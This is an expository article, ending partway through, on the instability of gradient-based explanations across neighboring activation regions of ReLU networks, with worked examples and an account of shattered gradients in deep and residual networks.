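# Instability of linear explanations across neighboring activation regions of ReLU networks

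## How a ReLU network becomes a linear formula at each input

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden neurons all apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that takes a number z and returns max(0, z). Positive values pass through unchanged, and negative values become zero. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into many regions, and inside each region the output is exactly a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant.

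An analyst who wants to explain an output can therefore write down the exact formula that produced it from the input. But a second input, so close to the first that a person could not tell them apart, may lie across the region's boundary, where another formula applies. The two formulas can rank the features differently even though the two outputs are almost equal.

### Switches and matrices

The input x is a list of d numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or facts about a loan applicant. The first layer computes several weighted sums of these numbers and adds a constant, the bias, to each. In matrix notation this is z₁ = W₁x + b₁, where W₁ holds the weights and b₁ the biases. Each entry of z₁ belongs to one hidden neuron, which applies ReLU to it and passes the result on. The second layer does the same with its own W₂ and b₂, and the output layer takes a final weighted sum without a ReLU. A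 classifier has one such output, a score, for each class. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, then apply the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. The softmax is curved, so the exact formulas below apply to the scores rather than the probabilities.

At any given input each hidden neuron is either on, meaning that its sum is positive, or off. The list of these states is the input's activation pattern, and all the inputs with the same pattern make up an activation region. Once the pattern is fixed, nothing non-linear remains: a neuron that is on multiplies its sum by 1, and a neuron that is off multiplies it by 0. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write this with one diagonal matrix D per layer, which has the layer's ones and zeros along its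 diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The first hidden layer then passes on D₁(W₁x + b₁), and for a network with two hidden layers substitution gives

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

or, after multiplying out,

f(x) = (W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The first bracket is a row of d weights, w, and the second is a single number, b. Together they form the local affine map w·x + b ("affine" means linear apart from a constant). Extra layers only make the products longer. The row w is also the gradient of the output, so each entry is the rate at which the output changes when only the corresponding feature changes.

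The product can also be read as a sum over routes through the network, and Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, uses this reading as a definition. Each route runs from a feature to the output through one neuron in each hidden layer. Its value is the product of the weights along it, and it is open only if every neuron on it is on. The slope for a feature is the sum of the values of its open routes. Because the weights stay the same from input to input, the gradient can change only when a neuron switches on or off, which opens or closes the routes through it.

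*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) includes a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The first-layer neurons receive x, y and −y, and their outputs are p, q and r. The second-layer neurons receive −p + q − r, q and r, and the network's output is the first neuron's output minus the second's plus the third's. At the input (1, 2), the first-layer sums are 1, 2 and −2, so the neurons are on, on and off. The second-layer sums are 1, 2 and 0, so the states are the same, because a sum of zero counts as off. With these states, the network reduces to (−x + y) − y = −x, and its gradient is (−1, 0). The feature y has no effect on the output here because it reaches the output along two active paths, and their contributions,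 y and −y, cancel.

### The shape of a region

The same arithmetic gives the region. The six neurons keep their states as long as x > 0, y > 0, −y ≤ 0, −x + y > 0, y > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. These conditions reduce to x > 0 and y > x, which define a wedge of the plane. The output is −x everywhere in that wedge.

A first-layer neuron is on when a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold, which is a linear inequality. A second-layer neuron receives a weighted sum of first-layer outputs. When the first-layer states are fixed, those outputs are affine in the features, so the second-layer neuron's condition is also a linear inequality. The same argument applies to each later layer. Each inequality defines a half-space, and Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) prove in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* that the region around an input is the intersection of these half-spaces, one for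 each hidden neuron. The region is therefore a convex polyhedron, so if two inputs have the same activation pattern, every point on the straight line between them does too, and one formula covers the whole segment.

The boundary of a deeper neuron is flat only within a single region of the layers below it. Where it meets a lower neuron's boundary, its coefficients change and it bends, so Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call these boundaries "bent hyperplanes". Sudjianto and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two neurons in the first hidden layer and four in the second. The first layer cuts the square of possible inputs into four quadrants, and the second layer cuts these into 11, 5, 5 and 1 pieces. The last quadrant stays whole because both first-layer neurons are off there, so the second layer receives the same values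 for every input and the output is constant. The network has 22 regions in total, while its six neurons allow 64 on/off patterns, so most patterns correspond to no input.

### When neighbors share a formula

Two activation regions are neighbors if they share a face of their boundaries. Typically they differ in the state of one neuron. Neighbors usually have different formulas, but the Stargalla network shows that they can share one. It has seven activation regions, five with some area and two that are only half-lines along y = 0. It uses just three formulas, 0, −x and −y, and −y holds in three of the five regions that have area. If an input starts with x > 0 and y < 0 and x drops below zero, the first neuron switches off. That neuron feeds a single second-layer neuron, which is off on both sides, so the output formula doesn't change. If instead y rises slightly above zero from the same starting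 point, four of the six neurons change state, but the formula is −y on both sides because the neurons that switch on contribute exactly what the others stop contributing.

An activation region is thus different from a linear region, which is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the gradient is constant. Researchers have often conflated the two. Stargalla and colleagues count six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in earlier work, and the number of regions in this small network ranges from three to seven depending on the definition.

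For most purposes, the difference between activation regions and linear pieces is small. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for generic weights most activation regions have different gradients, and *SkelEx and BoundEx* (2023) reports that the two counts usually matched in the networks it examined. The matching gradients in the Stargalla network depend on weights of exactly 1, −1 and 0, and a small random change to the weights would make them differ. However, if an entire layer is off, no route reaches the output, so the gradient is zero and regions that differ only in the layers below merge into one flat piece. A small change to the weights does not undo this. Maxout neurons output the largest of several linear functions and so have no off state. For these networks, *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) proves that two activation regions share a gradient only for a set of weights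 of measure zero. In a ReLU network with typical weights, the linear formula therefore changes at most boundaries between activation regions.

### Reading the formula as an explanation

A gradient explanation scores each feature by its entry in w. When the input is a picture, the scores can be drawn as a saliency map, often after taking absolute values. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value, so feature i scores wᵢxᵢ. Its inventors proposed it to make the maps sharper, but in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) argue that the multiplication has a more basic justification. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while gradient × input measures how much the feature contributes to the output. Their example is a linear model of an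 investor's capital in ten years, equal to 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars and the second only 10,000. The two methods can therefore rank the same features in opposite orders.

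Contributions should add up to the quantity they explain, as they do in the investment example. In a ReLU network, the products wᵢxᵢ add up to w·x, but the output is w·x + b, so their sum differs from the output by the region's constant b. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that gradient × input sums to the output when the network has no biases. When it has biases, one must also add each bias multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias, and these extra terms sum to b.

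The constant in a local linear formula can account for the entire output. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the slope is 0, so gradient × input gives the only feature a score of zero and the constant accounts for the entire output. At x = 0.5 the constant is zero and the feature accounts for everything. An ordinary regression has one intercept, but each region of a ReLU network has its own. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that, because a local affine map in d features consists of d + 1 numbers, no list of d scores can in general both stay the same throughout a region and allow a reader to recover the output.

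In trained image classifiers the constant can be large. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) examined a photograph of a gazelle that received a score of 18.3 from the network ResNet-50. The contributions summed to something very different from 18.3, whether computed at the input or at later layers, and for many layers the sum was negative. The paper also surveyed more than 20 classifiers and found that setting all biases to zero ruined most of them. The ruined networks all used batch normalization, a rescaling step whose stored averages act as additional biases. Older networks without that step, such as VGG-16, were barely affected. When ResNet-50 was retrained without biases, it recovered more than 99 percent of its performance, and its contributions summed exactly to the score. But the best saliency maps obtainable from it were no better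 than before, and Grabska-Barwińska concluded that the contributions in an explanation don't need to sum to the score. That seems right as far as it goes, because a correct total doesn't show whether the individual contributions are informative.

The split of the output between the features and the constant also depends on where each feature's zero is set. Armenta notes that one can shift every feature by a fixed amount, as when a program subtracts the average brightness from a photograph, and adjust the first-layer biases to compensate. The network still computes the same function of the original photograph, with the same gradient, but the split changes.

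### Exact where it holds

The local affine map matches the network exactly at every point of its activation region, unlike methods that fit a simple model to the network's behavior near an input and accept some error. This exactness depends on using ReLU or another piecewise linear activation function. With a smoothly curved activation function, there is generally no region, however small, where a single linear formula is exact.

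At a point exactly on a boundary, the matrix formula can give the correct value but the wrong slope. Armenta gives the example of ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1, which equals x. At x = 1 both neurons receive zero and count as off, so the formula reduces to the constant 1, whose slope is 0 instead of 1. An exact value guarantees a correct gradient only if the region where the formula applies has nonzero volume. Boundary points take up no volume, so an input picked at random from a continuous range will almost never be one.

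Chu and colleagues require an interpretation to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar interpretations. The matrix derivation establishes exactness, but it establishes consistency only for inputs in the same region, where w is identical. For neighboring regions, it guarantees only that the two formulas give the same output on the shared boundary, because the network's output is continuous. It doesn't limit how small a region can be or how much the weights can differ from one region to the next.

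## A small network worked by hand: what changes at a boundary

A network with two inputs and one bend is enough to reverse an explanation:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5).

On positive inputs, this is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, because x₁ and x₂ equal ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and those two neurons are always on. The third neuron, ReLU(x₁ − 0.5), is off when x₁ ≤ 0.5 and on when x₁ > 0.5, so the line x₁ = 0.5 separates two activation regions. The network reduces to x₁ + x₂ on the left of this line and to x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ − 0.5) = −x₁ + x₂ + 1 on the right.

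| | Input (0.49, 1) | Input (0.51, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Local affine map | x₁ + x₂ | −x₁ + x₂ + 1 |
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Gradient × input | 0.49 and 1 | −0.51 and 1 |
| Constant | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the output is a credit score and x₁ is the share of available credit that an applicant uses. With x₂ fixed at 1, the score rises to 1.5 at x₁ = 0.5 and then falls. Two applicants who use 49 and 51 percent get the same score, but in a gradient explanation credit use counts in favor of the first and against the second. Both explanations are correct, because a slight increase in credit use would raise the first applicant's score and lower the second's.

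Gradient × input can also have the wrong sign near the boundary. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. At (0.49, 1) the score for x₁ is 0.49, which is exactly how much the output falls, from 1.49 to 1, when x₁ is set to zero. At (0.51, 1) the output also falls by 0.49, but the score of −0.51 implies that it would rise. The estimate fails because nearly all of the interval between 0.51 and 0 lies in the other region, where the slope is +1.

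*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a more extreme example, a single ReLU with a bias of −10. Just above x = 10, the output is a small ε, but gradient × input assigns 10 + ε to the feature and −10 to the bias. Just below x = 10, both scores are zero. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, compares the input with a chosen reference input and divides the difference in output among the features. In the paper's example, it assigns ε to the feature. For the credit score, with a reference of (0, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 0.49 on both sides of the boundary. The score no longer jumps, but it now depends on the reference, and an applicant can't tell from it whether using slightly more credit would help.

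### Why the jump is perpendicular to the boundary

In the credit example, only the slope for x₁ changes. This follows from a general rule about the gradient jump, the difference between the gradients on the two sides of a boundary.

Let the formulas on the two sides be w·x + b and w′·x + b′. The network's output is continuous, so the formulas agree at every point of the shared face. Take any two points p and q on the face, write down the agreement at each, and subtract:

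(w′ − w)·(p − q) = 0.

The jump w′ − w is therefore perpendicular to every direction within the face. Since the face has d − 1 dimensions in a d-dimensional space, the jump must be a multiple of the face's normal. Lindsey (2026), in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces*, proves a version of this rule that also covers the constant. If the face lies where u·x + β = 0, the two formulas differ by v(u·x + β) for some number v, so the gradient jumps by v·u and the constant by v·β. In the credit example, u·x + β is x₁ − 0.5 and v is −2, so the gradient jumps by (−2, 0) and the constant by 1.

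The two explanations therefore differ only for movement across the boundary, not along it. A feature's slope can change only if the boundary's normal has a nonzero entry for that feature. But a hidden neuron in an image classifier can depend on thousands of pixels, so the normal to its boundary can have thousands of nonzero entries. One crossing can then change the scores of all those pixels, in fixed proportions to each other.

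### The size of the jump when one neuron switches

Continuity determines the jump's direction but not its size. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, derive the size for the usual case, in which a single neuron changes state. Since a slope is a sum over open routes, a neuron that switches on adds exactly the routes through it. Each new route consists of a part that leads from the feature to the neuron and a part that leads from the neuron to the output, and every first part can combine with every second part. The sum over the new routes is therefore a product:

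gradient jump = (sensitivity of the output to the neuron) × (the neuron's own input gradient).

The sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes with the neuron's output. The neuron's own input gradient is the gradient of the weighted sum that enters it. For neuron i in the second of three hidden layers, the matrix version is

w′ − w = (W₄D₃W₃eᵢ)(eᵢᵀW₂D₁W₁),

where eᵢ is a column with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The neuron's boundary is the set of inputs where its weighted sum is zero, so its input gradient is perpendicular to that boundary, as the continuity argument requires.

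In the credit example, the sensitivity is −2 and the neuron's input gradient is (1, 0), so their product is again (−2, 0). The same rule holds in the second layer of the six-neuron network of Stargalla and colleagues. For positive x and y, one second-layer neuron receives −x + y and feeds the output with weight 1. It is off when y < x, where the output is −y, and on when y > x, where the output is −x. The gradient jumps from (0, −1) to (−1, 0), a change of (−1, 1), which is 1 times the neuron's input gradient. The output is −1 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but only y affects it at the first point and only x at the second. This is reasonable because the network computes minus the smaller of the two numbers.

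In a classifier, each class's output has its own sensitivity to the neuron. When the neuron switches on or off, each class's saliency map changes by that sensitivity times the neuron's input gradient. These changes form the rows of a rank-one matrix, since they are all multiples of the same pattern. If two classes have the same sensitivity, their maps change by the same amount, so the gradient of the difference between their scores stays the same.

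Neither factor is very informative alone, because both can change while the function stays the same. For example, suppose a neuron's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved. The neuron's input gradient doubles and the output's sensitivity to the neuron halves, so the jump is unchanged.

The one-neuron formula assumes that each face belongs to the boundary of exactly one neuron. Grillo and Montúfar prove that this holds for generic weights in fully connected networks; the exceptions are weights that satisfy certain polynomial equations. Armenta's function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1 is one exception, because two neurons switch at x = 1 and their jumps cancel. Stargalla and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can detect all such cancellations in a network with one hidden layer. A path through a corner where two boundaries meet also switches two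 neurons at once, but shifting the path slightly separates the crossings. The perpendicular rule needs none of these assumptions, because its proof uses only continuity.

### Why the output hides the jump

Suppose an analyst keeps using the old formula after the input has crossed the boundary. On the boundary the formula is still right. Beyond it, the error grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, at a rate equal to the length of the gradient jump. After a step of length t past the boundary, the error is therefore at most

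‖w′ − w‖ · t,

with equality if the step is perpendicular to the boundary. The bound holds until the input reaches another boundary. In the credit example the old formula x₁ + x₂ gives 1.51 at (0.51, 1) instead of 1.49, an error of 2 × 0.01. As t shrinks, the error in the output shrinks with it, while the gradient jump keeps its full size.

Second derivatives also fail to show that a boundary is near. On a smooth curve, a large second derivative indicates that the slope will soon change. For piecewise linear functions, Aziznejad, Campos and Unser (2021) note in *Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation* that the matrix of second derivatives is zero everywhere except on the boundaries. Every second derivative is therefore zero at (0.49, 1), just as it would be far from the boundary.

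An analyst can tell from the hidden neurons when a boundary is near. Lee and colleagues use them to compute the region margin, the distance from an input to the nearest boundary of its region. They divide the absolute value of each neuron's weighted sum by the length of that neuron's input gradient and take the smallest result. At (0.49, 1) the three neurons give 0.49, 1 and 0.01, so the margin is 0.01. The margin does not give the neighboring region's gradient, but the one-neuron formula does. An analyst who knows which neuron is nearest to switching can add or subtract its jump to get that gradient without evaluating the network in the neighboring region.

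Counting regions ignores the size of the jumps. If the coefficient −2 in the credit example were −0.002, there would still be two regions, but their explanations would be nearly identical. Aziznejad and colleagues propose a measure of a function's roughness that accounts for jump size by multiplying the length of each gradient jump by the area of the shared face and adding up the results. For the credit example over a unit square, the measure is 2 when the coefficient is −2 and 0.002 when it is −0.002.

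### Many crossings

The gradient at one input equals the gradient at another plus the sum of the jumps along any path between them. The size of that sum depends heavily on the jumps' directions. Suppose a path crosses 100 boundaries, each with a jump of length 0.1. If all the jumps point the same way, the gradient changes by 10. If they lie along one line with independent random signs, the typical change is √100 × 0.1, or 1. If the signs alternate, the change never exceeds 0.1 along the path. Deep networks with random weights are a separate case because their gradients at nearby inputs can be almost uncorrelated.

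A function that Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used to show the power of depth makes the alternating case extreme. On the interval from 0 to 1, the tent map

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0. Each half of the tent covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so a second application of T turns each half into a complete tent. Every further application doubles the number of peaks and the steepness of the slopes. Ten applications, written T¹⁰, give 512 peaks and slopes of +1024 and −1024, on 1,024 pieces that are each 1/1024 wide.

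The network for T¹⁰ needs only two neurons in each of ten layers. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a parallel channel that carries x unchanged through such a network, and on this interval one more neuron per layer is enough for that. Thirty hidden neurons can thus compute

g(x) = x + 0.01·T¹⁰(x).

Since T¹⁰ stays between 0 and 1, g never differs from x by more than 0.01. On a graph of ordinary size, it would look like a slightly thick diagonal line. But its slope is 1 + 10.24 = 11.24 on half of the pieces and 1 − 10.24 = −9.24 on the other half, so no piece has a slope close to 1, the slope of x.

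At x = 0.3 the output is 0.308, and the exact local formula is −9.24x + 3.08. At x = 0.301 the output is 0.303, and the formula is 11.24x − 3.08. Gradient × input therefore gives the only feature a score of −2.77 at the first point and +3.38 at the second, and the constant term nearly cancels the score both times. The gradient changes by 20.48 between the two regions, but the next boundary is never more than 1/1024 away, so one region's formula is wrong by at most 0.02 within the neighboring region.

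The large number of regions is not what causes the trouble. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* also presents a construction by Yarotsky that combines the same tent maps to approximate x²:

x − T(x)/4 − T²(x)/4² − … − T¹⁰(x)/4¹⁰,

where T² means T applied twice. This function equals x² at every multiple of 1/1024 and is straight in between. It has exactly the same 1,023 boundary points as g. Here, though, each crossing raises the slope by about 0.002, always in the same direction, so the slope climbs steadily from nearly 0 to nearly 2. Neighboring explanations almost agree, and each is close to 2x, the slope of the smooth curve. The difference lies in the weight on the steepest component. T¹⁰ enters g with a weight of 0.01 and Yarotsky's sum with a weight of about one millionth.

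### Which slope explains the function

The right slope for g depends on how far the user of the explanation intends to move x. Within a single piece, the local slope of 11.24 or −9.24 is exact, and it is the one needed to reproduce the network's arithmetic at one input. For a step of 0.1, the output changes by between 0.09 and 0.11. A slope of 1 predicts a change of 0.1, while 11.24 predicts 1.124. Someone deciding whether to raise x by 0.1 therefore needs the slope of 1, even though the gradient of g is never 1 where it is defined.

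*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) states this dependence as a "no free lunch" theorem. Many explanation methods fit a simple function to the network over some neighborhood of the input, but any such function fits badly over some other neighborhood. There is therefore no point in searching for the best explanation before choosing a neighborhood. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes a similar point about a wider set of choices, including the reference input, and recommends that researchers report those choices along with the scores.

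A sign reversal can be a real feature of the function rather than noise that a longer step should average away. In the credit example, the reversal at x₁ = 0.5 marks a real peak, and an applicant at 0.49 who raises x₁ to 0.8 will see the score fall from 1.49 to 1.2. In g, the reversals hardly matter to anyone who moves x by more than about a hundredth. A pair of neighboring formulas isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, because in both cases the slope changes sign while the output barely moves. An analyst also has to look at the width of the regions or at outputs farther away.

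The example g is contrived and fragile. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar sawtooth network, and most of its linear pieces disappeared. They also proved that, for networks with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A network of thirty neurons would then typically have tens of pieces rather than a thousand. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) adds that the sawtooth needs few neurons but large weights. By the paper's measure, the total weight size of any ReLU network that computes T applied L times is at least (2ᴸ − 1)·2ᴸ, which is over a million for L = 10. Training that penalizes large weights should therefore tend not to produce such functions, although someone trying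 to manipulate an explanation could still choose an atypical network.

Any one network also has a largest jump, because s hidden neurons allow at most 2ˢ activation patterns and therefore finitely many gradients. For the k-fold tent map, every slope is 2ᵏ or −2ᵏ and every jump has size 2ᵏ⁺¹. The largest jump depends on the network and its weights, and the accuracy of the output does not bound its size. If g used twenty applications of T instead of ten, it would still stay within 0.01 of x, but its slopes would be about +10,487 and −10,485.

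## Shattered gradients in deep random networks

The function g has a jagged slope because its weights were chosen to produce one, but random weights can have a similar effect in a deep network. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* while studying why residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a copy of its input, train so much better than plain deep networks, even when well-chosen initial weights keep the gradients from exploding or vanishing. Their explanation was that in a plain deep network, before training, the gradients at different inputs are nearly uncorrelated, which they call shattering.

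### Slopes along a line

Gradients of real networks have thousands of entries and are hard to visualize, so Balduzzi and colleagues built networks with one input, one output, and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They set the weights at random and, without training, computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. A linear network would have the same slope at all 256 inputs.

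In the network with one hidden layer, every first-layer weight is 1, and the neurons differ only in their thresholds and output weights. When x passes a neuron's threshold, the neuron switches on and adds its output weight to the slope. The output weights are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07. As x increases, the slope therefore takes up to 200 small steps in random directions. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that with more and more neurons its graph approaches Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. (The horizontal axis has to be the fraction of neurons that are on, because the thresholds are not evenly spaced in x.)

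Here there are many small jumps with independent signs. Once 100 neurons are on, the slope typically has size √100 × 0.07, or 0.7, and the next jump changes it by about a tenth of that. The correlation between the slopes just before and just after the jump is √(100/101), or 0.995. The slope can change a lot over the whole line, but nearby inputs get similar explanations.

With 24 hidden layers, the graph looks like white noise, in which each value is independent of the last. Balduzzi (2026) repeated the experiment in *Differential Functionalism*, a paper about the structure of conscious experience, and compared the slopes at adjacent grid points, which are only 0.016 apart. Across random networks, these slopes were almost perfectly correlated at depth 2 and uncorrelated at depth 24.

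Both 24-layer networks have an important extra step: before each ReLU, they subtract from the neuron's sum its average over the whole batch of inputs. Balduzzi holds these averages fixed while computing the gradients, so they act as ordinary biases and each network is still piecewise linear in x.

### Counting shared routes

One can explain the white noise by writing a slope as the sum of the values of its open routes. Suppose that each layer has N neurons and that the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance 2/N, a common choice for ReLU networks. The value of a route through L layers is a product of L weights, so its variance is (2/N)ᴸ. Two different routes are uncorrelated, even if they share most of their weights, because at least one weight belongs to only one of them and averages to zero. One can therefore ignore products of different routes when computing the covariance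 between the slopes at two inputs, which leaves the number of routes open at both inputs times (2/N)ᴸ.

To count those routes, Balduzzi and colleagues assume that the two inputs are "typical": in every layer, half the neurons are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as if coin flips had decided the states. Each input then has (N/2)ᴸ open routes, which gives its slope a variance of 1. The two inputs share (N/4)ᴸ of them, so the covariance is

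(N/4)ᴸ × (2/N)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ.

Since both variances are 1, this is also the correlation. With 200 neurons per layer, 100 are on for each input and 50 are on for both, so each layer halves the proportion of open routes the inputs share. The correlation is about 0.001 after 10 layers and 0.00000006 after 24.

Smaller differences also compound with depth. If the inputs shared 90 of their 100 active neurons in each layer instead of 50, the same calculation would give 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08.

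The count treats the on/off states as given and averages only over the weights. In an actual network, each layer's states depend on all the earlier weights, which *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes as a major challenge in analyzing random ReLU gradients. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the exponential decay to persist under changes to their model, but they don't expect the precise numbers to.

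### What normalization does to the overlap

The exponential decay depends on the assumption that a quarter of the neurons are on for both inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues checked this assumption in 100 random networks with 100 neurons per layer. It held on average in networks with batch normalization, which centers each neuron's sum over a batch of inputs and rescales it to a standard spread. Without normalization, the share of neurons on for both inputs rose with depth. By layer 50, each neuron was either on for all the inputs or off for all of them, so it created no boundary between them.

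Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher (2018), in *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs*, provide the reason. They consider very wide random ReLU networks without biases or normalization and follow the angle θ between the signals that two inputs produce. One layer changes it to θ′, where

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

A right angle between two inputs shrinks to 71 degrees after one layer and 60 after two, and it approaches zero with more layers. The angles that Tsuchida and colleagues measured in networks of up to 128 layers closely followed the formula. Apart from its size, the signal reaching the deeper layers is therefore almost the same for every input.

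These angles can replace the coin flips in the route count. A proportion 1 − θ/π of the neurons that are on for one input are also on for the other, which is one half only if the signals are perpendicular. For two inputs that start at a right angle, multiplying these proportions over the layers gives a correlation of about 0.03 after 10 layers and 0.005 after 24. The correlation is still low, but it now falls roughly as the inverse cube of the depth instead of exponentially. For two inputs that start one degree apart, the correlation after 24 layers is 0.88.

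So depth alone does not turn the gradients at close inputs into white noise. Centering also contributes a lot, because it removes what the signals have in common and leaves their differences. In the experiment on a line, it also supplies biases. Without biases, a ReLU network with a single input has only two slopes, one for positive x and one for negative x, however deep it is.

Networks can separate close inputs somewhat even without normalization. *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023) proves that in wide ReLU networks at initialization, when two inputs point in nearly the same direction, the angle between their gradients is larger than the angle between the inputs. In a linear network, the two angles are equal. However, these are the gradients used in training, taken with respect to the network's weights rather than its input features.

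Batch normalization also makes a network harder to explain. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) points out that the normalization depends on the batch and behaves differently in training and later use. While the averages come from the current batch, the formula at one input depends on the other inputs in that batch. It depends on the network and the input alone only when the averages are fixed.

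### Why skip connections help

In a plain network, every route has to pass through a neuron in each layer, and a change of input may switch that neuron off. A skip connection, which carries the copy of the input past a layer, adds routes that avoid the layer's neurons, so nothing in that layer can close them. Balduzzi and colleagues analyze a simple version in which layer l computes

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + β·W·ReLU(xₗ₋₁),

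where β sets the strength of the branch that contains the neurons. Take β = 1 without normalization. For typical inputs, the branch contributes 1 to the variance of the slope and 1/2 to the covariance, as in a plain network, and the skip connection contributes 1 to both. Each layer then multiplies the variance by 2 and the covariance by 3/2, and the correlation after L layers is (3/4)ᴸ. That is far larger than 1/2ᴸ, but it is only 0.06 after 10 layers and 0.001 after 24. Scaling every layer down by √2 stops the variance from growing and leaves the correlation as it was.

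Batch normalization makes a much bigger difference. It standardizes the signal that enters each branch, while the signal on the skip connections keeps accumulating. By layer l, the accumulated variance is about l and the next branch adds only 1, so the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 1/l and the covariance by 1 + 1/(2l). The fiftieth layer therefore lowers the correlation by only 1 percent. Balduzzi and colleagues were surprised that batch normalization protects the correlation in a residual network, since it keeps the overlap low in a plain one.

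Reducing β to between 0.1 and 0.3, as some designers of residual networks had done to stabilize training, weakens the branches further. The table gives the correlations the model predicts for typical pairs of inputs.

| Network | Correlation after L layers | L = 10 | L = 24 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2ᴸ | 0.001 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Residual, no normalization | (3/4)ᴸ | 0.06 | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
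| Residual, normalized, β = 1 | about 1/√L | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Residual, normalized, β = 0.1 | about 1/√(1 + 0.01(L − 1)) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The last entry, a correlation of 0.7 for β = 0.1 and 100 layers, is correct, although the paper's theorem appears to contradict it. The theorem gives the correlation as being of order 1/(β√L). That expression equals 1 at 100 layers and exceeds 1 for fewer layers, which is impossible for a correlation. It is a good approximation only when β²L is large, which for β = 0.1 takes around a thousand layers. By the exact computations in the paper's appendix, the variance is 0.01 × 99 + 1 = 1.99 and the covariance, a product of 99 factors, is 1.41, so the correlation is their ratio, 0.71.

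Lowering β raises the correlation but also makes the network closer to linear. With β = 0.1, the branches of a 100-layer network together contribute about half the variance of the slope. The other half comes from the route that skips every layer, which is the same for all inputs. At β = 0, the correlation would be perfect and the network would be linear.

The same trade-off appears in a variant of highway networks, an older design with skip connections. If the branch has weight 1/√L and the skip connection has weight √(1 − 1/L), where L is the number of layers, the predicted correlation tends to 1/√e, about 0.61, as L grows. But Balduzzi and colleagues note that each layer also does less as L grows.

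Later work derived the factor 1/√L in other ways. *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reviews results showing that this branch scale keeps the variance of a residual network's output bounded as depth grows, while larger branch scales make it explode. The paper's own theorems cover smooth activation functions, for which the second derivative measures how fast the slope changes. In plain networks with the standard critical initialization, which keeps the typical size of the slope constant from layer to layer, the variance of the second derivative grows in proportion to depth. In residual networks with branches scaled by 1/√L, it stays bounded. The theorems do not apply to ReLU, whose second derivative is zero wherever it exists, but ReLU networks show a similar pattern, in which the slope can change faster across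 inputs as depth grows even though its typical size stays stable.

Balduzzi and colleagues also examined untrained convolutional networks with depths from 2 to 50 layers. The inputs were batches of 256 photographs from CIFAR-10, and all the networks used batch normalization. In the two-layer networks, the input gradients formed visible groups of similar gradients. At 50 layers, these groups had disappeared from the plain network but remained in the residual network with β = 0.1. So the effect also occurs in networks with more than one input.

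### Starting from a linear network

If shattering is what makes deep plain networks hard to train, a plain network that starts without it should train well. To test this, Balduzzi and colleagues designed the "looks linear" initialization. It replaces each ReLU with a pair that passes on both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), and it gives the next layer weights W for the first and −W for the second. The next layer then receives

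W·ReLU(z) − W·ReLU(−z) = W·z,

and the whole network is linear.

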